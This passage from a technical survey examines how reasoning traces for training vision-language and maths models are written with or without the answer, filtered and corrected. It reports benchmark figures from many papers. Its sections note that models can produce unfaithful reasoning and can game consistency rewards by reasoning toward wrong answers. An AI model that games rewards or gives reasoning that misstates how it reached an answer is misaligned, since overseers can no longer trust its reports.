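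A support check is hard to run well. If a trace states its result early, removing the last line does not hide the answer. A capable reader may also ignore the trace and solve the problem alone, so the pipeline should measure how often the reader succeeds with only the question. A single reading can also be misleading. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes an experiment that sampled several answers after each thought, for object detection and trajectory prediction. In about a quarter of cases, a thought that scored above average led to a below-average answer, or the reverse.

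### GUI-Libra

The training data for *GUI-Libra*, the screen agent by Yang and colleagues, comes from public recordings of phone and web tasks. An initial cleaning left about 170,000 steps, and GPT-4.1 wrote a reasoning trace for each. The model received the instruction, the history, the recorded action and a screenshot with a small red circle marking the target. Its prompt was to explain why it would take this action without mentioning the action or the circle, since both were "outcomes of hindsight".

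PC Agent-E's prompt contained similar instructions, but GUI-Libra's pipeline offers the recorded action only as a reference, and the writer may choose another if it can justify the choice. This freedom is useful because some recorded actions are wrong, and a writer that had to defend them all would have to invent reasons for the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found errors in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates in AndroidControl, one of their sources.

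The writer also describes the element it wants to use, but the dataset keeps the click coordinates from the original recording. If the writer prefers a different button, its reasoning no longer fits the stored click. Two filters then look for mismatches and faulty recordings:

1. Qwen3-VL-8B attempts each step ten times from the screenshot, instruction and history. The pipeline discards the step if fewer than three attempts match the recorded action.
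2. Qwen3-VL-32B reads the writer's description of the element and draws a box around that element on the screenshot. The pipeline keeps the step only if the recorded click falls inside the box.

In the GIMP example, a writer might choose Canvas Size when the person clicked Scale Image. The click would then fall outside the box around Canvas Size, and the pipeline would drop the step. But neither filter checks the reasoning. If the writer argued for Canvas Size and then named Scale Image as the target, the trace would pass.

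Filtering by repeated attempts removes difficult steps as well as faulty ones. If the smaller model finds the recorded action 10% of the time, the step has only a 7% chance of being kept, however good its trace is.

Filtering kept about half of the data, or 81,000 steps. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered data and on the filtered data, and the filtered data gave better results in most comparisons. On AndroidControl's multi-step tasks, filtering raised accuracy by 4.5 points with one attempt per step and by 6.3 points with four. The test has 398 steps, so 4.5 points is about 18 steps. The comparison applied both filters together, so some of the gain may come from removing wrong clicks rather than reasoning that didn't fit.

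The filtered traces seem to help the agent. After further reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter agent completed 25.2% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, while a version that neither trained on reasoning nor wrote any in use completed 12.2%. So traces written with the action already known can be much better than none, but there was no comparison with traces written for the same steps without knowing the action.

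### Models as judges

Most pipelines that check support or validity use another model to read the trace. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge about 719,000 responses that vision-language models had written during reinforcement learning. GPT-5 extracted the conclusion of the reasoning and compared it with the final answer. If it found no conclusion, it counted the response as inconsistent.

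Calling GPT-5 for every response during training would be expensive, so Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate its judgements. The classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of held-out examples overall, with 97% agreement on visual puzzles and 81% on mathematics. In mathematics it missed 24% of the inconsistent traces and wrongly flagged 14% of the consistent ones. These error rates don't include any mistakes GPT-5 itself made.

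These error rates matter most when inconsistent traces are fairly rare. If 100 of 1,000 mathematics traces were inconsistent, the classifier would remove 76 of them, along with about 125 consistent traces. The share of inconsistent traces would fall from 10% to 3%, but most of the discarded traces would be consistent.

Validity is harder to judge, because a trace can contain a bad step and still lead smoothly to its answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of finding faulty solutions with correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.90 when measured against the judgments of human experts. The F1 score is high only if a judge finds most of the faulty solutions and raises few false alarms.

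They also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that marks each solution from 0 to 10 against a list of criteria written for that problem. It scored 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model of the same size that received only a general list of fault types, and 0.38 for a judge trained to reward individual steps. Problem-specific criteria seem to help, but Gemini wrote them and also supplied the training scores, so part of the advantage may come from Gemini's ability. Of the solutions that the trained judge gave full marks, 17.6% were faulty.

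### How often correct answers have faulty reasoning

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for correct final answers and gave it 1,024 attempts at each problem in AIME 2024. It reached the correct answer at least once on 57.9% of the problems, but did so with a solution that Gemini judged sound on only 26.7%.

Human annotators found six kinds of fault in this model's solutions with correct answers, and some were much worse than others. One solution might divide by x without checking that x isn't zero, which is harmless if x turns out to be 2. Another might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, which is invalid even though the result is correct. One fault, which Mang and colleagues call a "Miracle Step", is a sudden jump from confused working to the right result. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar case,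 in which a model assumed three values of a function without giving a reason and used them to reach the correct answer.

To find out where Miracle Steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other faults. The model may have memorised some of these answers during its original training, in which case thought bootstrapping could select traces that jump to a remembered answer.

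Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake less often, but they still made them on a deliberately difficult test. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the smaller model had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning. Among the correct answers from leading models of 2025, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because the problems were selected this way, these rates are unsuitable as estimates for ordinary problems. Newer models may also do better.

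Questions about images show a more basic failure, in which the trace and the answer do not match. After reinforcement learning on answers alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered about three-quarters of the visual puzzles in PuzzleVQA. The reasoning did not support the answer in roughly 17% of those correct responses, according to the GPT-5 judge used by Cao and colleagues.

Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, studied models that receive a request such as "something to hold soapy water" and draw a box around a suitable object. The reward depended on how much the model's box overlapped the recorded box. Training made the boxes more accurate, but 15.8% of the newly correct ones came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training. In one case the model boxed a pair of scissors while describing a knife.

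### Rewarding agreement

A developer can also build these checks into the reward, so that the model learns to write traces that match its answers. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) proposes a version for multiple-choice questions. The method keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the options and has the model answer again. The reward is highest when both answers are correct and agree. Reasoning that consists only of "the answer is D" should earn a low reward, because D now labels a different option. Compared with a reward for correct answers alone, this method raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics with images.

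Cao and colleagues combined their classifier's score with the usual reward in two ways. Summing the two let differences in consistency dominate when most attempts at a question were correct or most were incorrect. Their preferred method compares attempts on correctness and consistency separately, then combines the results. CVBench tests visual perception, and "inconsistent" means that the reasoning did not support the answer.

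| Reward for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CVBench accuracy | CVBench inconsistent | PuzzleVQA accuracy | PuzzleVQA inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 77.8% | 8.1% | 76.1% | 16.3% |
| Correctness and consistency, summed | 76.1% | 1.2% | 75.3% | 0.6% |
| Correctness and consistency, compared separately | 78.2% | 7.4% | 76.6% | 3.4% |

Summing the rewards almost eliminated inconsistency but lowered accuracy. A model can earn a consistency reward by reasoning badly and then giving the wrong answer that its reasoning implies. Even with the preferred method, the share of PuzzleVQA responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 21.0% to 22.7%.

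Better accuracy doesn't prove that the reasoning improved. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the preferred method raised PuzzleVQA accuracy from 51.1% to 63.4%, yet 99.9% of the responses remained inconsistent. The gain must have come from something other than agreement between the traces and the answers.

Sun and colleagues reward the trace more directly. They replace the model's answer with the recorded one, and their "thinking reward" is the average probability the model assigns to that answer's tokens after the trace. A second reward multiplies the thinking reward by the overlap between the predicted and recorded boxes, minus 0.1, so a trace that supports the recorded answer is penalised if the model then draws its box somewhere else.

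| Rewards added to box overlap | Trace names the right object | Right object and right box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 61.4% |
| Second reward only | 83.1% | 61.2% |
| Thinking reward only | 85.1% | 62.3% |
| Both | 86.6% | 63.7% |

These results are for requests involving a typical use of an object, but unusual uses showed the same pattern. The improvements are small, and they suggest that requiring traces to agree with their final answers does little unless something also pushes the model to improve its traces.

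Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for correct answers with their judge's score for the whole solution. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and the share of AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini helped create the reward and also judged the results, which could have favoured the model trained with that reward, but a human check found no such preference. Harmless errors became more common, probably because the solutions contained more steps.

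### Why rationalised traces pass

Most of these methods deal with models that attempt a problem without seeing the answer, so their reasoning can fail to support the answer they give. An answer-conditioned writer composes the trace to end at the recorded answer, so a rationalised trace passes the answer check almost automatically and the support check nearly as easily. The answer-conditioned traces that harmed Lee and colleagues' student model had all reached the correct answer.

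*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) assumes that correct reasoning always leads to the right option, while incorrect reasoning may lead to any of them, and gives the highest consistency reward to reasoning that reliably reaches the right one. This assumption is sensible for attempts made without knowing the answer, but it breaks down when the writer knows the answer and can make a bad argument lead to the right option every time.

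Validity checks catch more, but they can still pass the trace that describes 101 as "a natural candidate" for a factor of 10,403, because the trace contains no false statement. To reject it, a judge would have to object that the choice of 101 is unexplained.

Agreement also doesn't show that the reasoning influenced the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after writing a trace. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median fall. The test examined the model's internal processing, not the quality of its traces as training data.

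### Telling a derivation from a leak

Support checks and Sun and colleagues' thinking reward both reward traces that make their answers predictable. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* treats a high value of much the same quantity, probabilistic anchoring, as a symptom of answer leakage. A trace consisting only of the answer would score extremely well on a support check that failed to remove the answer from the trace.

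Suppose a model that answers immediately gives 101 as a factor of 10,403 only 1% of the time, and either of the earlier traces raises this to nearly 100%. Probabilistic anchoring is then the same for both traces, so a filter based on it could not separate them. A pipeline could instead test whether a writer without the answer would have taken the same steps. It could stop each trace before an important step, let the model continue many times without the answer, and count how often it takes that step.

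In this hypothetical case, the model might propose 101 without a reason in 1% of continuations. In 40%, it might notice that 10,403 is one less than 102 squared, and in 90% of those it might then use the difference of squares. The unexplained guess makes the answer 100 times as probable, but the guess had only a 1% chance, so the trace contributes nothing beyond the answer itself. The derivation makes the answer just as probable, but its steps have a combined chance of 36%.

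This test would take a lot of compute, and a judge would have to decide which continuations take the same step. It would also flag rare insights that have good reasons behind them, so a person or a stronger model should look for a reason before the pipeline discards an unusual step. Answer-blind traces that reached the recorded answer would be a useful comparison, because they show how predictable the answer becomes when a model works it out. No such traces exist for problems the model never solves blind, which are the ones where pipelines such as STaR reveal the answer.

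## Filtering traces that contradict the image

The reasoning in a trace can be correct but rely on details that the image doesn't show, and a judge that reads only the text will not detect this. A writer given the answer can therefore describe whatever the image would have to contain for that answer to be right.

Suppose a chart shows a shop's monthly sales, with a bar at 30 for January and one at 45 for March. The question is how many more items the shop sold in March than in January, and the recorded answer is 15. A model that has seen the answer might write:

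> The January bar reaches 25 and the March bar reaches 40. Since 40 − 25 = 15, the shop sold 15 more items in March.

The trace passes an answer check because its final answer matches, a support check because a reader who saw only the two heights would also get 15, and a text-only validity check because the subtraction is correct. But both heights are wrong, and a student trained on many such traces could learn to state values without reading them from the image.

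When a trace is written without the answer, the answer check catches most errors of this kind, because a misread bar usually changes the result. If every bar's height is a multiple of 5 from 0 to 50, there are 121 possible pairs of readings for January and March, and March is 15 above January in eight of them. A writer that guessed both heights without knowing the answer would fail the check 93% of the time. A writer that knows the answer can pick any of the eight pairs and still pass the check, though only one matches the chart.

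### Checking perception separately

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, test a trace's statements about the image separately from its reasoning. They needed step-by-step traces for questions whose datasets contained only answers. GPT-5.1 wrote several traces for each question without seeing the answer, with an instruction to leave out any detail that the image didn't clearly support. GPT-5.1 then acted as the judge, this time with the answer, and checked three things:

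- **Visual fidelity:** the image visibly supports every statement about it.
- **Reasoning faithfulness:** every step follows from verified observations, the question, stated background knowledge or established theorems.
- **Answer correctness:** the final answer means the same as the recorded one.

A trace had to pass all three checks. The chart trace would fail only the first. The second check also rejects traces that use the recorded answer as a premise or merely restate it, so it addresses rationalisation more directly than most filters do. The final set contained traces for 8,936 questions with images and 5,788 without. Generating and checking all of DRT's training data cost about $670 in API fees, so a second call to a model need not be expensive.

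A strict test of visual fidelity may also remove good traces. The judge's instructions forbid measurements that are not observable in the image. If a bar has no printed value, a trace that estimates it from the axis could fail, and the training set would then favour images with printed values.

Xu and colleagues used the accepted traces as references for reinforcement learning. A judge compared the student's steps with the reference, gave partial credit for matching steps when the final answer was wrong, and reduced the reward for matches that relied on invented values. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 66.1%, compared with 64.5% when the reward covered only the answer and the format. They did not train a model on unfiltered references, so the effect of the three checks is unknown.

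The filter matters more in this design because the judge that set the rewards, Qwen3-235B-A22B, can't see images. It could recognise an invented bar height only by comparing the student's trace with the reference. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the same attempts, their rewards correlated at about 0.94 with Qwen's. But they used the same references, so a reference that puts the January bar at 25 could mislead all three.

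### Questions that need no image

A model that isn't given the answer can still invent an observation that passes the filter if the answer is easy to guess. For example, a model asked in which month a shop sold the most ice cream can guess July and then describe a tall bar for July.

*LaViT* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes such questions. It trains a small model to imitate both a larger model's text and its attention to the image, meaning the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. The larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answers questions from Visual-CoT, a dataset in which a box marks the relevant part of each image. *LaViT* keeps an example only if the larger model answers correctly, a text-only model can't solve the question, and at least 20% of the larger model's attention to the image falls inside the box.

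A text-only model can guess the right answer to a question that needs its image. With four options, removing every question the model answers correctly on a single guess would discard a quarter of the questions that do need the image. Removing a question only if three independent attempts all succeed would reduce that loss to under 2%.

The attention threshold is harder to justify. In a sample of 1,000 questions, the share of attention inside the box averaged 18.8% when the larger model answered correctly and 9.2% when it didn't. The threshold is above the average for correct answers, so it probably discards many good traces. It also favours large boxes. Attention spread evenly over the image would pass if the box covered a quarter of it, but a box covering 1% would need 20 times its proportional share of attention. A model can also attend to the January bar and still misread its height.

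Wu and colleagues also found that accurate text may not teach a student to use the image. They fine-tuned a student on the larger model's responses alone and compared the two models' attention to the image. It differed most at words for attributes and spatial relations, with an average divergence of 1.39, compared with 1.11 at function words. The distance between the models' internal representations was about the same for all kinds of word. The difference in attention isn't necessarily a fault, because two models can attend to different parts of an image and both be right. But it would also arise if the student had learned to produce plausible descriptions from the wording of the question.

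In a more direct test, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026, *ProSR*) asked versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 480 questions about spatial relations, first with the real images and then with blank ones of the same size.

| Training | Correct with a blank image | Same answer with real and blank images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered traces | 36.9% | 38.5% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on answers and format | 53.5% | 57.9% |
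| Followed by reinforcement learning with ProSR's penalties | 32.1% | 33.8% |

Rewarding correct answers made the model much better at answering without the image. Some of this improvement may be memorisation, since the test questions came from the same pool as the training data. Either way, a correct answer from such a model is weak evidence that it used the image, so checking only answers would be a poor way to filter its traces.

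One of ProSR's penalties applies when the model gives the same answer with and without the image and its uncertainty follows a similar pattern in both traces. Adding this penalty alone raised average accuracy on five spatial benchmarks from 64.0% to 67.1%. Adding a second penalty, for uncertainty that rises again late in a trace, raised it to 69.3%. The benchmark gains are better evidence than the lower blank-image figures, because training directly targeted the model's behaviour on blank images.

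### Extra images that display the answer

Some datasets include extra images with their worked solutions, such as an enlarged detail or an annotated diagram. These can show a teacher where to look, but they can also reveal the answer. For example, the extra image for a maze might show the whole route. A teacher that sees this image can just follow the line, which doesn't help a student that sees only the unmarked maze.

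*OPLD* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a teacher such images and a written rationale, and has it score a student that sees only the original image and question, an arrangement similar to that of VC-OPD, described earlier. The OPLD student reasons in internal numerical states instead of words. Before training, GPT-5.4 reviewed each example, including the answer and all the images. The pipeline dropped the whole example if the extra material displayed the answer, marked the correct option or made reasoning unnecessary. GPT-5.4's instructions were to keep an example when uncertain.

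This review and a formatting check removed 49,232 of the 178,695 examples (28%) from the Zebra-CoT dataset, but none of the 88,257 from Visual-CoT. One likely reason is that the extra material in Visual-CoT points to part of the original image. For example, an enlarged price tag shows the answer to a question about the price, but the same tag is already in the image the student receives.

The comparisons of training methods in *OPLD* all used the filtered data, so they don't measure the filter's effect. Even with displayed answers removed, the teacher still depended on the extra material. Without it, the teacher scored below the untrained model on three of four benchmarks, though by less than two points each time. On about 5,000 held-out examples similar to the training data, the teacher answered 72.6% correctly with the extra material. A model trained without it reached 29.4%, and rose to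 65.4% after learning from the teacher. Privileged images can therefore be very useful on familiar tasks even after the most obvious leaks are removed.

### Correcting a trace instead of discarding it

Discarding traces loses the items whose images the writer often misreads. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) repair the traces instead. The model they want to improve first writes a trace without seeing the answer. Qwen3-VL then receives the image, the question, the trace and the recorded answer, and corrects sentences that conflict with the image. In the chart example, it should replace 25 and 40 with 30 and 45.

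Training makes the corrected trace more probable relative to the original. It also uses deliberately bad traces as negative examples, some written with parts of the image masked and others written under a prompt to rely more on general expectations than on the image. Fang and colleagues report fewer invented details across five reasoning models. Removing uninformative words from traces, another part of their method, also reduced invented details when used alone, so the corrections don't account for the whole improvement.

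They chose to improve the traces because an earlier test had found that the final answer usually contained invented content when the trace did, and almost never when it didn't. The test looked for mentions of objects that are not in the image, a task in which the answer can repeat the trace's mistakes. The link should be weaker for the chart question, where two wrong heights can give the right difference.

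Showing the corrector the answer brings back some of the original risk. Suppose the March bar stands at 50 and the recorded answer of 15 is a mistake. A trace written without the answer might correctly give the two values as 30 and 50 and the difference as 20. To match the recorded answer, the corrector could change 50 to 45, which would contradict the image. It would be safer for the corrector to compare each sentence with the image before being shown the answer.

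### Screens before and after an action

Recordings of screen tasks allow a check that a single photograph doesn't, because the next screenshot shows what the action did. The pipeline behind OpenCUA, by Wang and colleagues, uses this information while still writing thoughts from the recorded actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays three roles:

1. A generator receives the goal, the history, the screenshots and the recorded action, and writes the thought. For mouse actions, it also sees a red marker and an enlarged view of the location.
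2. A reflector compares the screenshots before and after the action, and checks the action and the thought against them. If the step was wrong or redundant, it explains why, and training skips that step. Otherwise it describes what changed.
3. A summariser rewrites vague task descriptions and rates the whole recording.

Suppose the person in the GIMP task first clicks Canvas Size by mistake. The next screenshot shows a dialog for changing the canvas, so the reflector can identify the error, and the following thought can begin by recognising it. The student then sees an example of recovery without learning to make the mistake. This kind of comparison could also have caught the thought in CUA-Suite that explained a pointer movement as heading to the Select menu when the person was about to draw a rectangle.

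The reflector can't determine whether the thought would have led to the action. In the GIMP trace that includes the name Scale Image but no search for it, the next screenshot would still confirm every statement, because the click opens a dialog with a width field.

Wang and colleagues tested several parts of the design on OSWorld. The student models compared below are based on Qwen2-VL-7B, but the two in the first comparison were trained on fewer recordings than the others.

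| What varied | Variant | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the training data | Shorter thoughts, no reflection | 11.5% |
| | Longer thoughts with reflection | 15.3% |
| Format of the training data | Thought and action | 13.1% |
| | Mixture of three formats | 18.5% |
| Format when in use | Action only | 16.9% |
| | Thought and action | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, thought and action | 17.6% |

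The 3.8 points from the richer reasoning amount to about 14 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student had become better at correcting itself. But the new thoughts also contained more planning and more reminders of earlier steps, so the gain doesn't measure how well the reflector removes false statements. Three runs of their later 7-billion-parameter agent under identical settings scored from 23.1% to 26.2%, so the smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret.

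### Filtered and unfiltered traces

*ProSR* directly compares filtered and unfiltered traces. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short traces for spatial questions from three datasets, and a set of rules kept 39% to 51% of them, depending on the dataset. To pass, a trace needed the right answer, a moderate length and few repeated sentences. It could use phrases such as "wait" at most twice, and at least 4% of its words had to come from a list of spatial expressions such as "left", "behind" and "clockwise".

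Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two models with the same training budget, one on the filtered traces and the other on an equally large set without the spatial rules.

| Benchmark | Unfiltered traces | Filtered traces |
|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 64.9 | 68.4 |
| ViewSpatial | 43.8 | 45.6 |
| EmbSpatial | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| SPAR-Bench | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Average | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Training on the filtered traces gave better results on all four benchmarks. The gains were largest on MindCube and SPAR-Bench, which share their sources with some of the training questions.

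Better agreement with the images is a poor explanation for these gains. The rule for "spatial grounding" counts words without checking the image, so "the cup is to the left of the plate" passes even if the cup is on the right. Filtering also barely changed the share of spatial expressions, which rose from 11.3% to 11.7% on the MindCube questions. The largest rise in any dataset was from 9.5% to 10.8%. Phrases of reconsideration were already rare. Most of the discarded traces therefore probably had wrong answers, but it is unclear from the paper whether the unfiltered set contained wrong answers too. If it did, an ordinary answer check could explain much of the improvement.

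### Errors that the writer and the judge share

In DRT and OpenCUA, the same model writes the traces and judges them. If GPT-5.1 misreads a bar because it follows the wrong gridline, it may follow the same gridline when it checks the trace. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces misread their image, and a judge catches 90% of the errors it wouldn't make itself and none of those it would. The judge will miss 10 of the 100 if it shares none of the writer's errors, but 55 if it shares half of them.

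A judge from another model family should help, though models trained on similar images may share weaknesses. DRT's judge sees both the trace and the recorded answer, so a correct difference of 15 could make bar heights of 25 and 40 seem more believable. A pipeline could instead ask the judge for each bar's height without showing it the trace or the answer, then compare its readings with those in the trace. This takes more calls and works best when the trace contains specific observations that the pipeline can turn into questions.

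### True but irrelevant observations

Visual support also does nothing to establish that an observation matters. Another trace for the chart might read:

> The vertical axis runs from 0 to 50. There is one bar for each month, and the March bar is taller than the January bar. The shop sold 15 more items in March.

Everything the trace describes is in the chart, but the observations fit a difference of 5 or 10 as well as they fit 15. A careful support check would reject the trace, since a reader couldn't get to 15 from it. A screen agent's thought is harder to judge. It can correctly describe the toolbar, the open photograph and the title bar, and then name Scale Image. A reader who knows GIMP would find the right menu entry from the instruction alone, so the thought would pass the check even though its description is irrelevant.

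Such descriptions may harm the student as well as waste training text. In OpenCUA's tests, the agent scored 0.9 points lower when it described the screen before thinking. Wang and colleagues examined individual cases and found that the descriptions often included elements unrelated to the task, which may have misled the agent. This explanation is plausible, but the difference is too small to establish the effect.

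A pipeline could test relevance by deleting one observation at a time and having a reader who can't see the image answer from what remains. The reader can't calculate the difference without "the March bar reaches 45", but can still calculate it without the range of the axis. The pipeline would also have to remove any sentence that states the answer or repeats the deleted observation.

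## Showing the writer less of the answer

Filters can only remove traces, so they don't help with an item that has no good trace to keep. On the hardest items, a model working without the answer may fail on every try. Showing it the answer produces a trace for each of these items but encourages rationalisation. Several methods therefore use the known solution but limit how much of it shapes the trace.

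### Telling the writer to hide the answer

The simplest attempt leaves the answer in the prompt and forbids the writer to reveal it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* tests two such prompts. One says three times that the explanation must not state or hint at anything in the solution. The other threatens the writer with severe punishment by "the Almighty Ruler" if it reveals any of the solution.

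Peng and colleagues compared these two approaches with an ordinary answer-conditioned prompt and a method that has the writer plan first. Higher scores in the table mean more anchoring, and 0 on the trajectory scale is again the answer-blind average.

| Prompt | Lexical anchoring | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring | Traces in the Reason zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
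| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Forbidding the writer to disclose the answer removed few of the answer's words from the trace, and the writing process came to depend slightly more on the answer. The trajectory score before rescaling rose from 31.5 to 34.7, about 10%.

Peng and colleagues explain the rise with ironic process theory, from a 1994 paper by the psychologist Daniel Wegner. Someone told not to think of a white bear has to keep checking for the thought, which keeps the bear in mind. A model told not to reveal an answer may likewise have to keep track of it to avoid revealing it.

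The data only weakly support this explanation. With Qwen3-8B, the trajectory score rose from 49.6 to just 50.8 and 50.4, and the share of traces in the Reason zone rose slightly instead of falling. After Peng and colleagues recalibrated an earlier measure of anchoring, it showed no reliable increase. The theory also predicts that a model told to hide the answer will attend to it more and represent it more strongly in its internal states, but Peng and colleagues left both predictions to future work.

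A simpler explanation may be enough. Trajectory anchoring measures the gap in uncertainty between a reader who has the answer and one who doesn't, and that gap closes once the result appears in the trace. Suppose the gap is 1 bit per token until then. The average is 0.5 bits if the result appears halfway through and 1 bit if it appears only at the end, even if the writer relied on the answer equally in both cases.

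### Planning before writing

The planning method, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has two stages. The writer first uses the question and the answer to produce a skeleton, a numbered list of short steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as "inference", "evaluation" or "backtrack", and a summary that names an operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The writer then produces the full trace from the question, the answer and the skeleton.

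For the problem of finding a prime factor of 10,403, a skeleton might read:

> 1. Plan: look for a way to write the number as a product.
> 2. Branch: compare trial division with an algebraic identity.
> 3. Inference: find the nearest square and factor the difference.
> 4. Evaluation: check that the smaller factor is prime.

The skeleton does not contain the number 101, so a trace that follows it has to do some work to reach that number. But the third step gives away the main idea, and the skeleton does not show where that idea came from.

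Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how much the skeleton S can reveal about the answer. For a skeleton of n steps,

I(A; S | Q) ≤ n · log₂ 8 + Σ ε_i

where I is mutual information in bits and ε_i bounds what the summary in step i gives away. Each label carries at most 3 bits, so the labels in a ten-step skeleton carry at most 30. That is little compared with a long chatbot response, but a whole number from 0 to 999 takes fewer than 10 bits. For short mathematical answers, the bound therefore guarantees nothing.

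It also doesn't cover the second stage, where the writer can still see the answer. The skeletons scored 4.7 on the unscaled measure of lexical anchoring, against 11.4 for the finished traces, so much of the answer's wording probably entered during the second stage. Trajectory anchoring, at 22.8 before rescaling, remained about ten times the answer-blind average. Peng and colleagues did not test hiding the answer once the skeleton was complete.

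The students still benefited, as the table shows for Qwen3-8B, which was trained each time on traces for the same 100,000 requests and answers. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation. For the last row, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the writer on examples of skeletons and matching traces.

| How the traces were written | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
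|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer helped a little with single requests but hurt in long conversations, while skeletons helped on every test. Planning the whole trace in advance seems to matter, because the ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2 when the trained writer alternated between skeleton steps and reasoning.

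Even with these gains, training on the traces hurt the student, which scored 70.0 on AIME before training. The trained writer had also learned from traces by a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, which may account for part of its advantage. The formulas for training the student in the last row include the answer as an input, although the student didn't have it in the tests, and Peng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

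### Hints for a stalled trace

A different approach keeps the solution away from the writer and gives it to a second model, which intervenes only when the writer gets stuck. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, call their version SPLICE. The writer, or "demonstrator", is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The "tutor" consists of models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, which have a human-written reference solution. For each problem, the procedure runs as follows:

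1. The tutor splits the reference solution into ordered substeps.
2. The demonstrator works on the problem without seeing the solution and writes up a result.
3. The tutor compares the write-up with the reference. The trace enters the dataset if five separate judgements all accept it.
4. Otherwise, the tutor finds the last paragraph of the trace that did useful work and deletes everything after it.
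5. The tutor writes a hint towards the first substep that is missing or wrong, rewords it in the demonstrator's style and adds it to the shortened trace. The demonstrator continues from there.

The hint's level of detail rises when an attempt gets no further than the best earlier one and falls when it makes progress. If the demonstrator were stuck on trial division for 10,403, the five levels might look like this:

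| Level | What the hint gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | I need to write 10,403 as a product. |
| 1 | A specific claim to establish | I should show that 10,403 is a difference of two squares. |
| 2 | A method | I should compare it with the nearest square and use a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). |
| 3 | An outline of the argument | It is one less than 102², so it factors as a difference of squares. Then I check which factors are prime. |
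| 4 | The missing step, carried out | 10,403 = 102² − 1² = 101 × 103. |

SPLICE still leaves some unexplained steps. A sudden suggestion to try a difference of squares is a smaller version of "a natural candidate is 101", and the student trains on it as though the demonstrator had produced it. But the procedure confines such steps to a few places. Hints made up only about 4% of the training text, and their tokens were six times less probable under the untrained student than the demonstrator's own.

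The demonstrator often ignored hints, or turned away from them with a word such as "wait" or "but". Mahdavi and colleagues therefore blocked a list of these words for 200 tokens after each hint and prevented the demonstrator from ending its reasoning in that span. This removes some expressions of doubt from the training text, but only just after each hint.

Without hints, the demonstrator in SPLICE solved 768 of 2,500 problems from AIME and mathematical olympiads, a yield of 31%. Hints raised the total to 2,130, or 85%. Even the most detailed hints failed on the other 370 problems.

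### Spliced, selected and unedited traces

Mahdavi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on several sets of traces from the same demonstrator. They tested each student on 90 recent AIME problems and on 45 olympiad problems that require a proof. Three AI judges scored the proofs from 0 to 7, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 |
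|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unedited attempt per problem | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Only the unaided successes | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE traces after removing faulty ones | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

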